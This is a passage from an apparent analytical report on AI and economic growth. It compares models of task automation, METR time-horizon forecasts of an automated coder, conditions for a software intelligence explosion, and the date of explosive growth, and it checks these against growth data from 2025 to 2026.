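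The pandemic is poor evidence for a high σ. Most people who moved online kept doing the same job from another place, which is weak evidence about whether extra remote workers could replace a bricklayer. The jobs that moved were also the easiest to move, and government support kept output up. The article acknowledges that a large share of remote tasks could explain the data as well as a high σ could. A large share would also make automation valuable, but output would still have a ceiling if σ is below 1.

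A critic of the article showed that even a correct estimate of today's σ could mislead. In the example, buyers switch easily between accounting and bricklaying, but each industry needs some remote and some in-person work in nearly fixed proportions. When remote work becomes cheap, buyers first switch to accounting, and σ for the whole economy appears to be 10. Then the in-person work in accounting becomes scarce, and output stops growing at about 2.3 times its starting level. A thousandfold increase in remote labour is far outside the range of the data, so the optimistic results are mostly extrapolation.

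Kording and Marinescu assume that σ between intelligence and physical work is below 1, based on an estimate of how easily capital replaces labour in manufacturing. This evidence is also indirect, but it leads to the opposite conclusion. Marinescu describes output growth flattening as AI keeps expanding after it has taken over all intelligence work, in a news article from Penn SP2, the University of Pennsylvania's school of social policy.

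### If robots come ten years later

Suppose AI can do all cognitive work in year 0, robots can do the rest in year 10, and there is plenty of compute throughout. The models then give different dates for the start of lasting fast growth:

| Model | Growth from year 0 to year 10 | Start of lasting fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo, physical work supplementary | Follows compute | Year 0 |
| Restrepo, physical work a bottleneck and σ below 1 | Output reaches a ceiling | Year 10 |
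| Bara, equal weights | Half the growth rate of compute | Year 0, with a further rise after year 10 |
| Epoch's remote-work formula, σ = 0.5 | One doubling, about 7% a year if it takes the decade | Not before year 10 |
| Epoch's remote-work formula, σ = 10 | More than 25% a year | Year 0 |
| *GATE*, with automation held at half of all tasks | Output reaches a ceiling | About year 10 |

*GATE* has no setting for a lag between automating cognitive and physical work, because its automated share depends only on compute. A modeller would have to hold the share at one half manually. If cognitive work is half of all tasks, automation would stop at the bottom of the 50% to 70% range in which growth becomes explosive in the default simulation. If it is 60%, growth might pass 30% a year before robots can do the physical tasks, but it couldn't stay above that rate.

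The ceiling of 5.8 also limits how much output can grow during the lag. If the labour composite takes the full ten years to rise from its level without automation to the ceiling, and capital keeps pace, output grows by about 19% a year. If the rise takes five years, output grows by 42% a year and then stagnates for five years. In Davidson's model, output can similarly rise only four- to sixfold without extra capital, which takes five to seven years at 30% a year. An economist who saw only the first few years could easily mistake this burst for the start of lasting explosive growth.

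The lag in robotics may matter less if compute is scarce. In Restrepo's compute-limited transition, firms automate the tasks that need a lot of compute last. If physical tasks are among them, and there wouldn't be enough compute to automate them for more than ten years anyway, the late arrival of robots doesn't delay growth.

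## Automation of AI research as the milestone

AI research needs robots much less than the rest of the economy does, because researchers do nearly all of it at a computer. AI could therefore take over most of this research while people still do most other kinds of work. Several forecasters use this event, or a step towards it, as their milestone instead of AGI. In their models, AI progress accelerates first, and some of the models leave out world output. Inferring anything about economic growth from their dates therefore takes a further step.

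### METR's time horizon

Most of these forecasts draw on METR's measurements of how long a task can be before AI systems usually fail at it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI system completes with 50% success. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each system attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

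A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the system must succeed more often, but the two have doubled at the same pace.

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released a revised set of tasks, on which the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before. The new tasks and smaller sample alone shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

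The tasks are now too short to measure the best systems reliably. METR's latest results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and the strongest systems have reached that limit. Tadepalli counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the revised set, but the lengths of 26 are estimates because METR has no successful human attempt to time. The longest task with a measured length takes 18.5 hours.

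All the original tasks involve software engineering or research, a limitation that METR discusses in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). This matters less for forecasts of AI research than for forecasts of AGI, but the tidiness of the tasks matters for both. The tasks have a clear scope, need little outside context and are scored automatically, whereas a researcher often has to decide what the problem is. METR also pays its human testers bonuses for speed and counts only their successful attempts, so the recorded times are probably shorter than a typical professional would need.

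### From a required horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project uses the horizon to predict when AI will take over programming at AI companies. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls this milestone the automated coder and defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company need not lay anyone off, so outsiders may find it hard to tell when it has reached the milestone.

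In the model, the automated coder is a compute threshold, which the forecaster sets indirectly:

1. The forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need.
2. The model extrapolates the relationship between horizons and effective compute to find how much effective compute would produce that horizon.
3. A path for effective compute, which depends on chips, human researchers and AI's own contribution to research, gives the date.

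If the horizon doubles every *D* years while effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, and the relationship stays the same, the distance to the threshold in OOMs is

$$G=D\,\log_{10}g\times\log_2\frac{H_{\text{required}}}{H_{\text{now}}}$$

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the 2025 update of Davidson's model, and the horizon doubles every four months, each doubling takes about 0.36 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. Reducing the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings and lowers the compute threshold by about 0.6 OOMs. Disagreements over Davidson's AGI requirement are much larger, spanning several OOMs.

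Daniel Kokotajlo made this reduction in April 2026, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. But the forecasters changed other inputs at the same time. They adopted METR's revised tasks, added three new models and shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

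The update does not give the number of months due to each change, but a rough calculation suggests that the faster trend mattered more than the lower requirement. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was almost four years away. If the whole wait shrank in proportion to the doubling time, it would be about a year shorter. Removing 1.6 doublings of four months each would shorten it by another six months. Lifland's forecast also suggests that the trend mattered more, since his median moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update mentions no change in his required horizon.

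Even with the lower requirement, a steady trend would not reach the automated coder by mid-2028. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader calculated that if the 80% horizon kept doubling every 125 days, it would reach one month in February 2029 and one year around May 2030. Kokotajlo's median is almost two years before that last date, so his forecast relies on the doublings getting faster. Some of the extra speed can come from AI's help with research. The rest has to come from each doubling taking less effective compute than the last, an assumption METR can't test on tasks far longer than those it has.

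### Coding speed-up and revenue

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) acknowledges two weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how strongly the trend should accelerate as effective compute grows, which can change the date enormously. The update therefore adds two other ways to set the compute threshold.

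Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. If the excess doubles every *D* months, the time left is

$$t=D\,\log_2\frac{U_{\text{required}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The table applies the formula to these values and to some alternatives from the update, counting from mid-August 2026.

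| Present uplift | Doubling time of the excess | Required uplift | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The required uplift has little influence on the forecast, which is the method's main advantage over the horizon. The present uplift matters much more, and the evidence for it is poor. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4. The figure had been 1.25 seven months earlier, so by their account the excess over 1 had grown twelvefold. Kokotajlo thinks employees probably exaggerate,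 but that a constant exaggeration would not affect the trend much. If they became more enthusiastic during those months, however, the survey would overstate the growth as well as the level.

The full model also includes a function that relates effective compute to the share of coding tasks AI can do. The function is an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so it reaches full automation at a finite level of effective compute. Lifland and his co-authors chose this shape because a curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would always leave some important coding tasks to people, which they consider unrealistic. They use the present uplift and its growth rate to position the curve, and then use the curve to find the effective compute at which AI can do every coding task.

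The second new method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The model extrapolates this relationship to a guessed revenue for a company that has just built the first automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing capacity a company reserves for customers.

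All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he found striking because he had guessed the inputs before seeing the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because he made all the guesses himself with a view already in mind, and all three methods use the same path for effective compute. The update says its authors may have leaned towards their existing opinions without noticing. With the inputs of Brendan Halstead, the third author, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He thought this was too confident and reduced it to 60%.

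The new methods made the forecast dates only slightly earlier. The authors now specify that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They had left this unclear in April, so the two sets of forecasts may not be for quite the same event.

### Two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

An automated coder would speed up research, but the speed-up might be temporary because AI's additional research has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding better algorithms. Tadepalli asks under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of physical computation. The literature calls this continued acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

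Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *R* the output of research, *L* the number of human researchers and *X* the number of digital researchers that the fixed hardware can run. The model has three main equations:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta},\qquad 1-f=A^{-\mu},\qquad X=cZA^{\eta}$$

The first equation describes how research improves technology. The constant δ sets the overall pace. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and the higher β is, the faster the difficulty of finding ideas rises. The second equation is the automation function, in which the share of research tasks left to humans, 1 − *f*, shrinks towards zero as *A* grows but never reaches it, as in the economies with a constant automation rate. In the third equation, *Z* is the fixed stock of physical computation, *c* is a constant, and η determines how quickly better technology increases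 the number of digital researchers this stock can supply.

Research combines its tasks in a CES formula with σ below 1, so the two ceilings on the labour composite from the first section, the total number of workers and the human bottleneck, also apply to research output:

$$R\le L+cZA^{\eta},\qquad R\le L(1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}=L\,A^{\mu/(1-\sigma)}$$

When *A* is large, the first ceiling grows like *A* to the power η and the second like *A* to the power μ/(1 − σ). Tadepalli proves that research output eventually grows with the smaller of these exponents, *m*. Dividing the first equation of the model by *A* then gives the growth rate of technology in the long run, up to a constant:

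$$g_A=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}\ \propto\ A^{\lambda m-\beta},\qquad m=\min\left\{\eta,\ \frac{\mu}{1-\sigma}\right\}$$

The growth rate keeps rising only if λ*m* is greater than β. Since *m* is the smaller exponent, both must pass the test:

$$r_E=\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}>1\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C=\frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}>1$$

Tadepalli calls *r*_E the efficiency returns and *r*_C the capability returns. When cumulative research doubles, the supply of digital researchers doubles *r*_E times and the ceiling set by human tasks doubles *r*_C times. A value above 1 means that a round of progress makes possible more research than the next round requires.

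If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, the tasks that still require humans hold research back (the Baumol effect). When only capability improves fast enough, AI can do more and more tasks, but they all share the same hardware, so each gets less computation. Because the hardware is fixed, greater efficiency is the only way to increase the number of digital researchers, whereas in an ordinary growth model investment would supply more machines.

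The model has no point at which AGI arrives and does not need one, because acceleration depends on how quickly the human share of research shrinks compared with how quickly research gets harder. Acceleration can therefore begin while people still do some essential tasks.

### Estimating both returns

Nobody can observe λ, β, μ or η separately, because the level of technology has no natural unit. The two returns are easier to estimate. If research effort and technology have both grown steadily over some period, the first equation of the model implies that β times the growth of technology equals λ times the growth of research effort, *g*_R. Each return then becomes a ratio of growth rates:

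$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R},\qquad r_C=\frac{g_f}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here *g*_ν is the growth of the work AI does per unit of computation on a given task, and *g*_f is the rate at which the human share shrinks. Tadepalli derives *g*_f from AI's time horizon *h*. He ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert and assumes AI can do every task up to length *h* and none beyond it. He weights tasks by the working time they take up, so the human share is the fraction of working hours spent on tasks longer than *h*.

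Above some length *h*₀, he assumes that these hours follow a Pareto distribution, the kind that Korinek and Suh use for unlimited complexity:

$$1-f=\bar F_0\left(\frac{h}{h_0}\right)^{-k}\quad\Rightarrow\quad g_f=k\,g_h$$

*F̄*₀ is the fraction of hours in tasks longer than *h*₀, and *g*_h is the growth rate of the horizon. A high *k* means a thin tail, so a longer horizon takes over the remaining work quickly. Horizons have grown partly because developers spend more on training. Since the model holds physical computation fixed, only the fraction *s* that comes from better software counts, which gives

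$$r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

The growth rates in the next table are continuous. A rate of 0.92 means growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and 1.93 means a factor of almost 7.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, *g*_ν | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Growth of research effort, *g*_R | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Growth of the 50% horizon, *g*_h | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
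| Software's share of horizon growth, *s* | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Tail index, *k* | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of these inputs and found the following:

| Result | Baseline | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
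| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in the 49% of draws where both conditions hold. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence, much of which is noisy.

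The median capability returns are much lower than the baseline because the baseline values for *k* and σ are towards the favourable end of their ranges. The estimate of *k* is especially fragile. It comes from the 15 tasks in METR's set that have measured lengths above four hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, *k* falls to 0.52. A doubling of the horizon then automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. Most of the longest tasks also have no measured human time, which may make the tail look thinner than it is.

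The level of automation implied by METR's tasks gives further reason to doubt that they resemble AI research. In the sample behind the estimate, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours. With *k* at 1.31, a horizon of 16 hours would leave humans only about 12% of the work, and the ceiling on research output would be around 200 times its level without AI. Kokotajlo puts the current speed-up in coding at 2. A severe shortage of computation for running AI could explain part of this difference, but it seems more likely that real research contains much more long and poorly defined work than METR's tasks do. Tadepalli needs only the slope of the tail, so an error in the level alone would not affect the result, but the slope is estimated from the same tasks and may also be wrong.

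The efficiency returns are even closer to the threshold of 1 and would reach it with a 6% reduction. Half the weight in the estimate goes to the falling price of using publicly available models at a fixed level of performance, adjusted for cheaper hardware. On its own, this evidence would give returns of about 1.4. The other half goes to three studies of training. The one that found little progress independent of scale would, on its own, give returns of 0.1. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

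Acceleration can also be gradual after the threshold is crossed. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the growth rate of technology by 2^(*r* − 1), where *r* is the smaller of the two returns. With *r* at 1.07, the growth rate rises by 5% per doubling of cumulative research and takes about 14 such doublings to double. Progress can accelerate faster early on, while human tasks are the main bottleneck and the higher capability returns apply.

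The model leaves out researchers' need for computation to run experiments, which could stop the acceleration even if both conditions hold. It also omits some of the gains from AI that chose research directions better than any human. The model would count only the AI's greater efficiency at that task, although its choices could make the whole research programme more productive.

### Starting from full automation

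Eth and Davidson (2025) start later, when AI already does all AI research. No human tasks remain to slow the research, so the capability condition no longer applies. Research output is proportional to the number of digital researchers, and progress accelerates if the efficiency returns exceed 1. Their estimate of these returns, based on several areas of computing, is between 1 and 4, which is more optimistic than Tadepalli's 1.07.

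The two starting points differ more in how they handle timing than in how often they predict acceleration. In Tadepalli's simulations, the efficiency condition alone holds in 56% of the draws, so assuming full automation would raise the frequency of acceleration by only 7 percentage points. But a forecaster who starts from full automation needs another model to estimate when it will arrive, and can learn little about acceleration before then. Tadepalli's conditions use rates that researchers can try to measure now, though his model cannot describe what happens once AI does all the research.

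Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also start from full automation of AI research. They relate the size of the explosion to the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further software research and the distance to the physical limits of efficiency. They give a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year.

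These models usually treat accelerating progress as the start of a path to infinity, since in them any lasting acceleration reaches infinite technology in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this depends on the choice of equation. If progress follows

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A\log A$$

its growth rate rises forever, but *A* is finite at every date. Ord also draws attention to the generation time, the time it takes to use one AI system to build the next. Suppose each generation takes three months. Even if every system improves on its predecessor by a larger factor than the one before, there are only four generations a year, and a finite number of improvements can't produce an infinite result. A singularity therefore requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero.

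Ord's objection concerns the later stages of an explosion, and people who use these equations generally expect them to fail before the singularity. The objection still matters for dates, because training a new system takes time. The August version of the AI Futures model simulates the leading training run, so new algorithms have an effect only after developers have trained a system with them. This change made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower.

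The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI to research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the ratio of the first to the second is below 1, the effect of an improvement fades over successive development cycles. Acceleration starts when the ratio passes 1, which can happen at any level of capability, so it need not coincide with a milestone such as the automated coder. If companies share their improvements, the industry can pass this threshold even if no single company does.

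### From AI research to the whole economy

An acceleration in software could also spread to other industries and gain strength from them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes three feedback loops and estimates the chance that each alone would sustain acceleration once AI does all AI research: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgements supported only by qualitative reasons.

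*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts two feedback loops into a growth model of the whole economy. In the technological loop, progress or automation in one of many research sectors can make research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the combined strength of the two loops overcomes the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

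Software and hardware can sustain accelerating growth together even when neither could alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software helps research enough to produce a further 0.9% improvement in software, while a 1% improvement in hardware produces a further 0.5% in hardware. In isolation, each sector's improvements get smaller every round. Now suppose that the 1% improvement in software also raises hardware by 0.2%, and that each 1% improvement in hardware raises software by 0.3%. The 0.2% grows to 0.4% through hardware's own feedback, which adds 0.12% to software. Together with the original 0.9%, software improves by a further 1.02%, slightly more than the initial 1%, so growth accelerates.

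In general, if two sectors have own returns *a* and *b* below 1, and *p* and *q* are the effects of each on the other, growth accelerates when

$$pq>(1-a)(1-b)$$

Tadepalli's estimate puts software progress almost exactly at the threshold where it can sustain itself with hardware fixed. If that is roughly right, even weak feedback from the rest of the economy could push it past the threshold, provided that human tasks do not become the bottleneck.

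In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in the other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity within six years, so growth must pass 30% a year before that. The simulation does not require AGI in the sense of AI that can do every task. Jones and Tonetti also let output finance research, but with automation at its historical pace, the resulting feedback takes more than a century to build up. The much faster pace of AI progress helps explain why the results differ so much.

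Bottleneck tasks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, a qualification that plays the same role as Tadepalli's capability condition. Ord points out that the model measures AI's progress by its computational efficiency, so it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. But his argument about generation times also applies here and makes the six years less certain. New software may spread in days, but the economic loop also depends on factories and laboratories, which take years to build.

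The simulation also assumes full automation of software research from the start. An automated coder, which Kokotajlo expects in 2028, would not be enough, because research also includes choosing questions and interpreting experiments. The six years therefore begin at a later milestone, and the date of faster economic growth depends on how long AI takes to get from automated coding to full automation of software research.

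## One milestone, several encodings: how the date of acceleration moves

Besides representing AGI differently, the models assume different growth in compute, cover different tasks and describe different economies, so their published dates do not show how much the encoding alone matters. A modeller can isolate its effect by giving several encodings the same path of effective compute and, where they include a date for AGI, the same date. The dates and growth rates below were calculated this way for this report, not published by the modellers, and are illustrations rather than forecasts.

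### Five encodings on one compute path

Suppose full automation requires 10³⁶ eFLOP, and the largest training run uses 5 × 10²⁵ eFLOP in January 2025, as in *GATE*. Suppose also that effective compute then grows tenfold (1 OOM) a year, the rate Korinek estimated and slightly slower than the 12-fold growth in the 2025 update of Davidson's model. Full automation is then 10.3 OOMs away and arrives in 2035.3, or around April 2035. Each automation function covers all tasks here, although Davidson designed his for cognitive tasks only.

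With a single threshold, as in Cotra's framework, AI has no effect on the economy before 2035.3. Davidson's gap of 4 orders of magnitude puts 20% automation at 10³² eFLOP, which the path reaches in 2031.3, four years before full automation. The automated share begins to rise two years before it reaches 20%.

On this path, *GATE*'s relative gap of 0.55 equals 5.7 orders of magnitude. The automated share stays at 10% until 2029.6 and then rises by about 16 percentage points a year, reaching 30% in 2030.9 and 50% in 2032.2.

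If task complexity has an upper limit and tasks are spread evenly below it, as in Korinek and Suh's bounded case, the share of tasks automated starts rising immediately. Starting from 10% in January 2025, it grows by almost 9 percentage points a year and reaches 50% around August 2029, just as GATE's function begins to rise.

The last encoding is a share that approaches 1 without reaching it. It has no AGI date to match, so two other points have to determine the curve. If the share is 10% at the start and 50% on the same date as in GATE, the human share after *t* years is

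$$1-f_t=0.9\,e^{-0.082t}$$

The share left to humans then shrinks by about 8% a year. AI can do 61% of tasks in 2035.3, when the other encodings reach full automation, and 95% by about 2060.

| Encoding | Share starts to rise | 20% | 30% | 50% | 95% | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 2035.3 | 2035.3 | 2035.3 | 2035.3 | 2035.3 | 2035.3 |
| Threshold with a 4-OOM gap (Davidson) | 2029.3 | 2031.3 | 2031.9 | 2033.0 | 2035.1 | 2035.3 |
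| Threshold with a relative gap (*GATE*) | 2029.6 | 2030.3 | 2030.9 | 2032.2 | 2035.0 | 2035.3 |
| Upper limit on complexity | 2025.0 | 2026.1 | 2027.3 | 2029.6 | 2034.7 | 2035.3 |
| Share that approaches 1 | 2025.0 | 2026.4 | 2028.1 | 2032.2 | 2060 | Never |

The two curves with a gap are never much more than a year apart. The date of 20% automation varies by nine years across the table, even though four of the five encodings have the same AGI arrival date.

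With maximum inference, all of GATE's dates would come two and a half years sooner, and the share would start to rise in 2027.1. The comparison leaves inference out so that every date depends only on training compute.

### The link from the human share to growth

To turn these shares into growth rates, take GATE's production function, in which the labour composite has an exponent of 0.65. With unlimited digital workers, the composite is at its ceiling, proportional to (1 − *f*) to the power −1/(1 − σ). If capital and the number of human workers stay fixed, taking logarithms and differentiating gives

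$$g_Y=0.65\times\frac{1}{1-\sigma}\times\frac{df/dt}{1-f}$$

The last factor is the yearly proportional fall in the human-only share. With GATE's default σ of 0.61, the first two factors multiply to 1.65, so a 10% fall in that share raises output by about 16.5%.

In GATE's function, the automated share of tasks rises by 0.159 a year. At the onset of automation, humans do 90% of tasks, so the human share shrinks by 17.7% a year and output grows by 29%. When half of tasks are automated, the same 0.159 is a larger fraction of the human share, which therefore shrinks by 32% a year, and output grows by 52%. In the curve whose automated share approaches 1, the human share always shrinks by 8.2% a year, which gives constant growth of 14% from January 2025 onwards.

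These rates are instantaneous. A steady 26% compounds to 30% over a year, so growth with GATE's function passes the explosive threshold as soon as automation begins.

| Encoding | Output growth when the share starts to rise | Output growth at half automation | Growth passes 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Output jumps | Output jumps | 2035.3 |
| Threshold with a 4-OOM gap (Davidson) | 14% | 58%, then 72% as the curve steepens | 2031.3 |
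| Threshold with a relative gap (*GATE*) | 29% | 52% | 2029.6 |
| Upper limit on complexity | 16% | 29% | 2029.0 |
| Share that approaches 1 | 14% | 14% | Never |

With the same compute and the same date for AGI, explosive growth begins between six years before AGI and the day it arrives. The order of the dates depends on how fast the human share is shrinking, not on how many tasks AI can do. With GATE's function, growth becomes explosive when AI can do 10% of tasks, but in the upper-limit case this happens at 45% because AI's share rises more slowly.

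The elasticity of substitution (σ) also moves the date, but by less than the choice of encoding can. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the multiplier falls from 1.65 to 0.93. Growth with GATE's function is then 16% at the onset and 30% at half automation, and it passes the explosive threshold in 2031.8 instead of 2029.6. If σ stays at its default value but displaced workers leave the workforce, the multiplier is 1 and growth passes the threshold in 2031.5.

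The growth link multiplies the elasticity by the speed of automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, contrasts the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model with the possible growth explosion in the model of Davidson and colleagues. Both models have bottlenecks, and this multiplication helps explain why their results differ.

The exponent of 0.65 is also uncertain. In a competitive economy with this production function, it equals the labour composite's share of income. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts labour's share of output in the US nonfarm business sector at 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. An exponent of 0.53 would cut all the growth rates by almost a fifth, so GATE's function would give 24% at the onset. But the composite includes digital workers, and national statistics would normally count their owners'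 earnings as capital income. If automation is partly why labour's share has fallen, 0.53 is too low.

### Limited compute and investment

The growth rates above are for the ceiling on output. Actual output can stay well below that ceiling if there are too few digital workers. GATE's default values for the computation needed to run digital workers can be used to estimate how much computation the economy needs to bring the labour composite within 10% of its ceiling.

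At half automation, this takes about 2 × 10²⁹ eFLOP a year if the planner divides computation among the tasks in the most efficient way. That is 18 times the capacity assumed for 2025, which should be easy to reach because half automation arrives after seven years on the common path. At 90% automation, the requirement is about 4 × 10³⁴ eFLOP a year, more than four million times the 2025 capacity. Running capacity would have to grow almost fivefold every year to meet it on time, in 2034.7.

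Running capacity could well grow more slowly than that, because some of the growth in the largest training run may come from giving it a larger share of the world's chips, which leaves fewer for running AI. The 52% growth at half automation is not very sensitive to the supply of digital workers, but the much higher rates near full automation are. At 90% automation, the growth link gives an instantaneous rate of more than 250% a year, which is not a forecast.

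The compute path itself also has to be paid for. At the hardware prices *GATE* assumes for 2025, the first training run needs $50 million worth of chips working for a year. If chips and algorithms keep improving at the model's initial rates of 27.5% and 70% a year, the cost of staying on the path rises steeply:

| Point on GATE's curve | Date | Chips needed for a one-year training run |
|---|---|---|
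| Onset of automation | 2029.6 | $60 billion |
| Half automation | 2032.2 | $2.8 trillion |
| Full automation | 2035.3 | $350 trillion |

The last figure is more than three times annual world output in 2025. Developers could reach the onset with budgets like those they already have, but full automation in 2035 would require much faster technical progress. If algorithms improved threefold a year until they reached GATE's limit of 10,000 times their 2025 efficiency, the final run would need about $8 trillion worth of chips. AI's contribution to research might make such progress possible. Without it, full automation would be delayed by more than the onset, so partial automation would last longer.

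The growth rates in the table assume fixed capital, so they could be too low or too high. Building more machines and factories would raise growth, but even keeping capital constant is expensive. *GATE* starts with a capital stock of $450 trillion, of which 6.5% wears out each year. Replacing what wears out costs about $30 trillion a year, including the extra cost of installing capital quickly, or a little over a quarter of world output. If people spent half of this money on chips instead, the capital stock would shrink by about 3% a year, which would lower growth by about one percentage point.

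### Slow adoption

Firms may not use AI on every task it can do, even when there is enough compute. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a study of the financial risks of rapid AI adoption, attributes this to the costs of verifying AI's work, assuring its quality, accepting legal liability and integrating AI into existing systems. The paper represents these obstacles with a diffusion function that stays below 1. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that *GATE* does not explicitly model how AI spreads through the economy.

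The effect of slow adoption depends on the form it takes. A fixed delay of three years between invention and use makes every date in the growth table three years later but leaves the growth rates unchanged. If firms instead use AI on only half of the tasks it can do, growth with GATE's function is 17% instead of 52% at the point when AI can do half of all tasks. Once AI can do every task, people still do half of the work, and the ceiling stops rising.

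Davidson guessed that adoption would take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. Suppose this rise starts in 2030.3, when AI can do 20% of tasks according to GATE's function, and is even. Output growth is about 15% a year at first and passes the explosive threshold in 2034.6, five years later than with immediate adoption. By then firms use AI for 53% of tasks, although it can do almost 90%. With adoption this slow, explosive growth starts less than a year before AGI, and the shape of the automation function affects the start date much less.

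### What growth in 2025 and 2026 rules out

Two of the five encodings imply that fast growth should already have started. With unlimited digital workers and immediate adoption, the upper-limit case gives growth of 16% a year from January 2025, and the share that approaches 1 gives 14%.

No such acceleration has happened. According to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and expects 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The slowdown in 2026 partly reflects higher oil and gas prices, and the IMF's economists think the AI boom has offset some of the damage. But the 2026 energy shock cannot explain why growth was only 3.5% in 2025.

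If automation were the only source of the 3.5% growth in 2025, the growth link implies that the share of tasks people actually do fell by at most 2.1% that year. The true figure is probably lower, because investment and other new technology also raised output. If the human share started at 90% and kept shrinking by 2.1% a year, it would not reach 50% until about 2053. For comparison, Jones and Tonetti estimate a historical automation rate of 1.7% a year.

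The growth link holds the number of workers fixed, so US productivity matches it more closely than total output does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but this estimate is preliminary and quarterly figures vary a lot. The Tribune gives an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, so growth over the latest year was no faster than the recent average. Even if automation caused the whole 0.7-point increase since 2019, the human share would have had to fall only an extra 0.4% a year to produce it.

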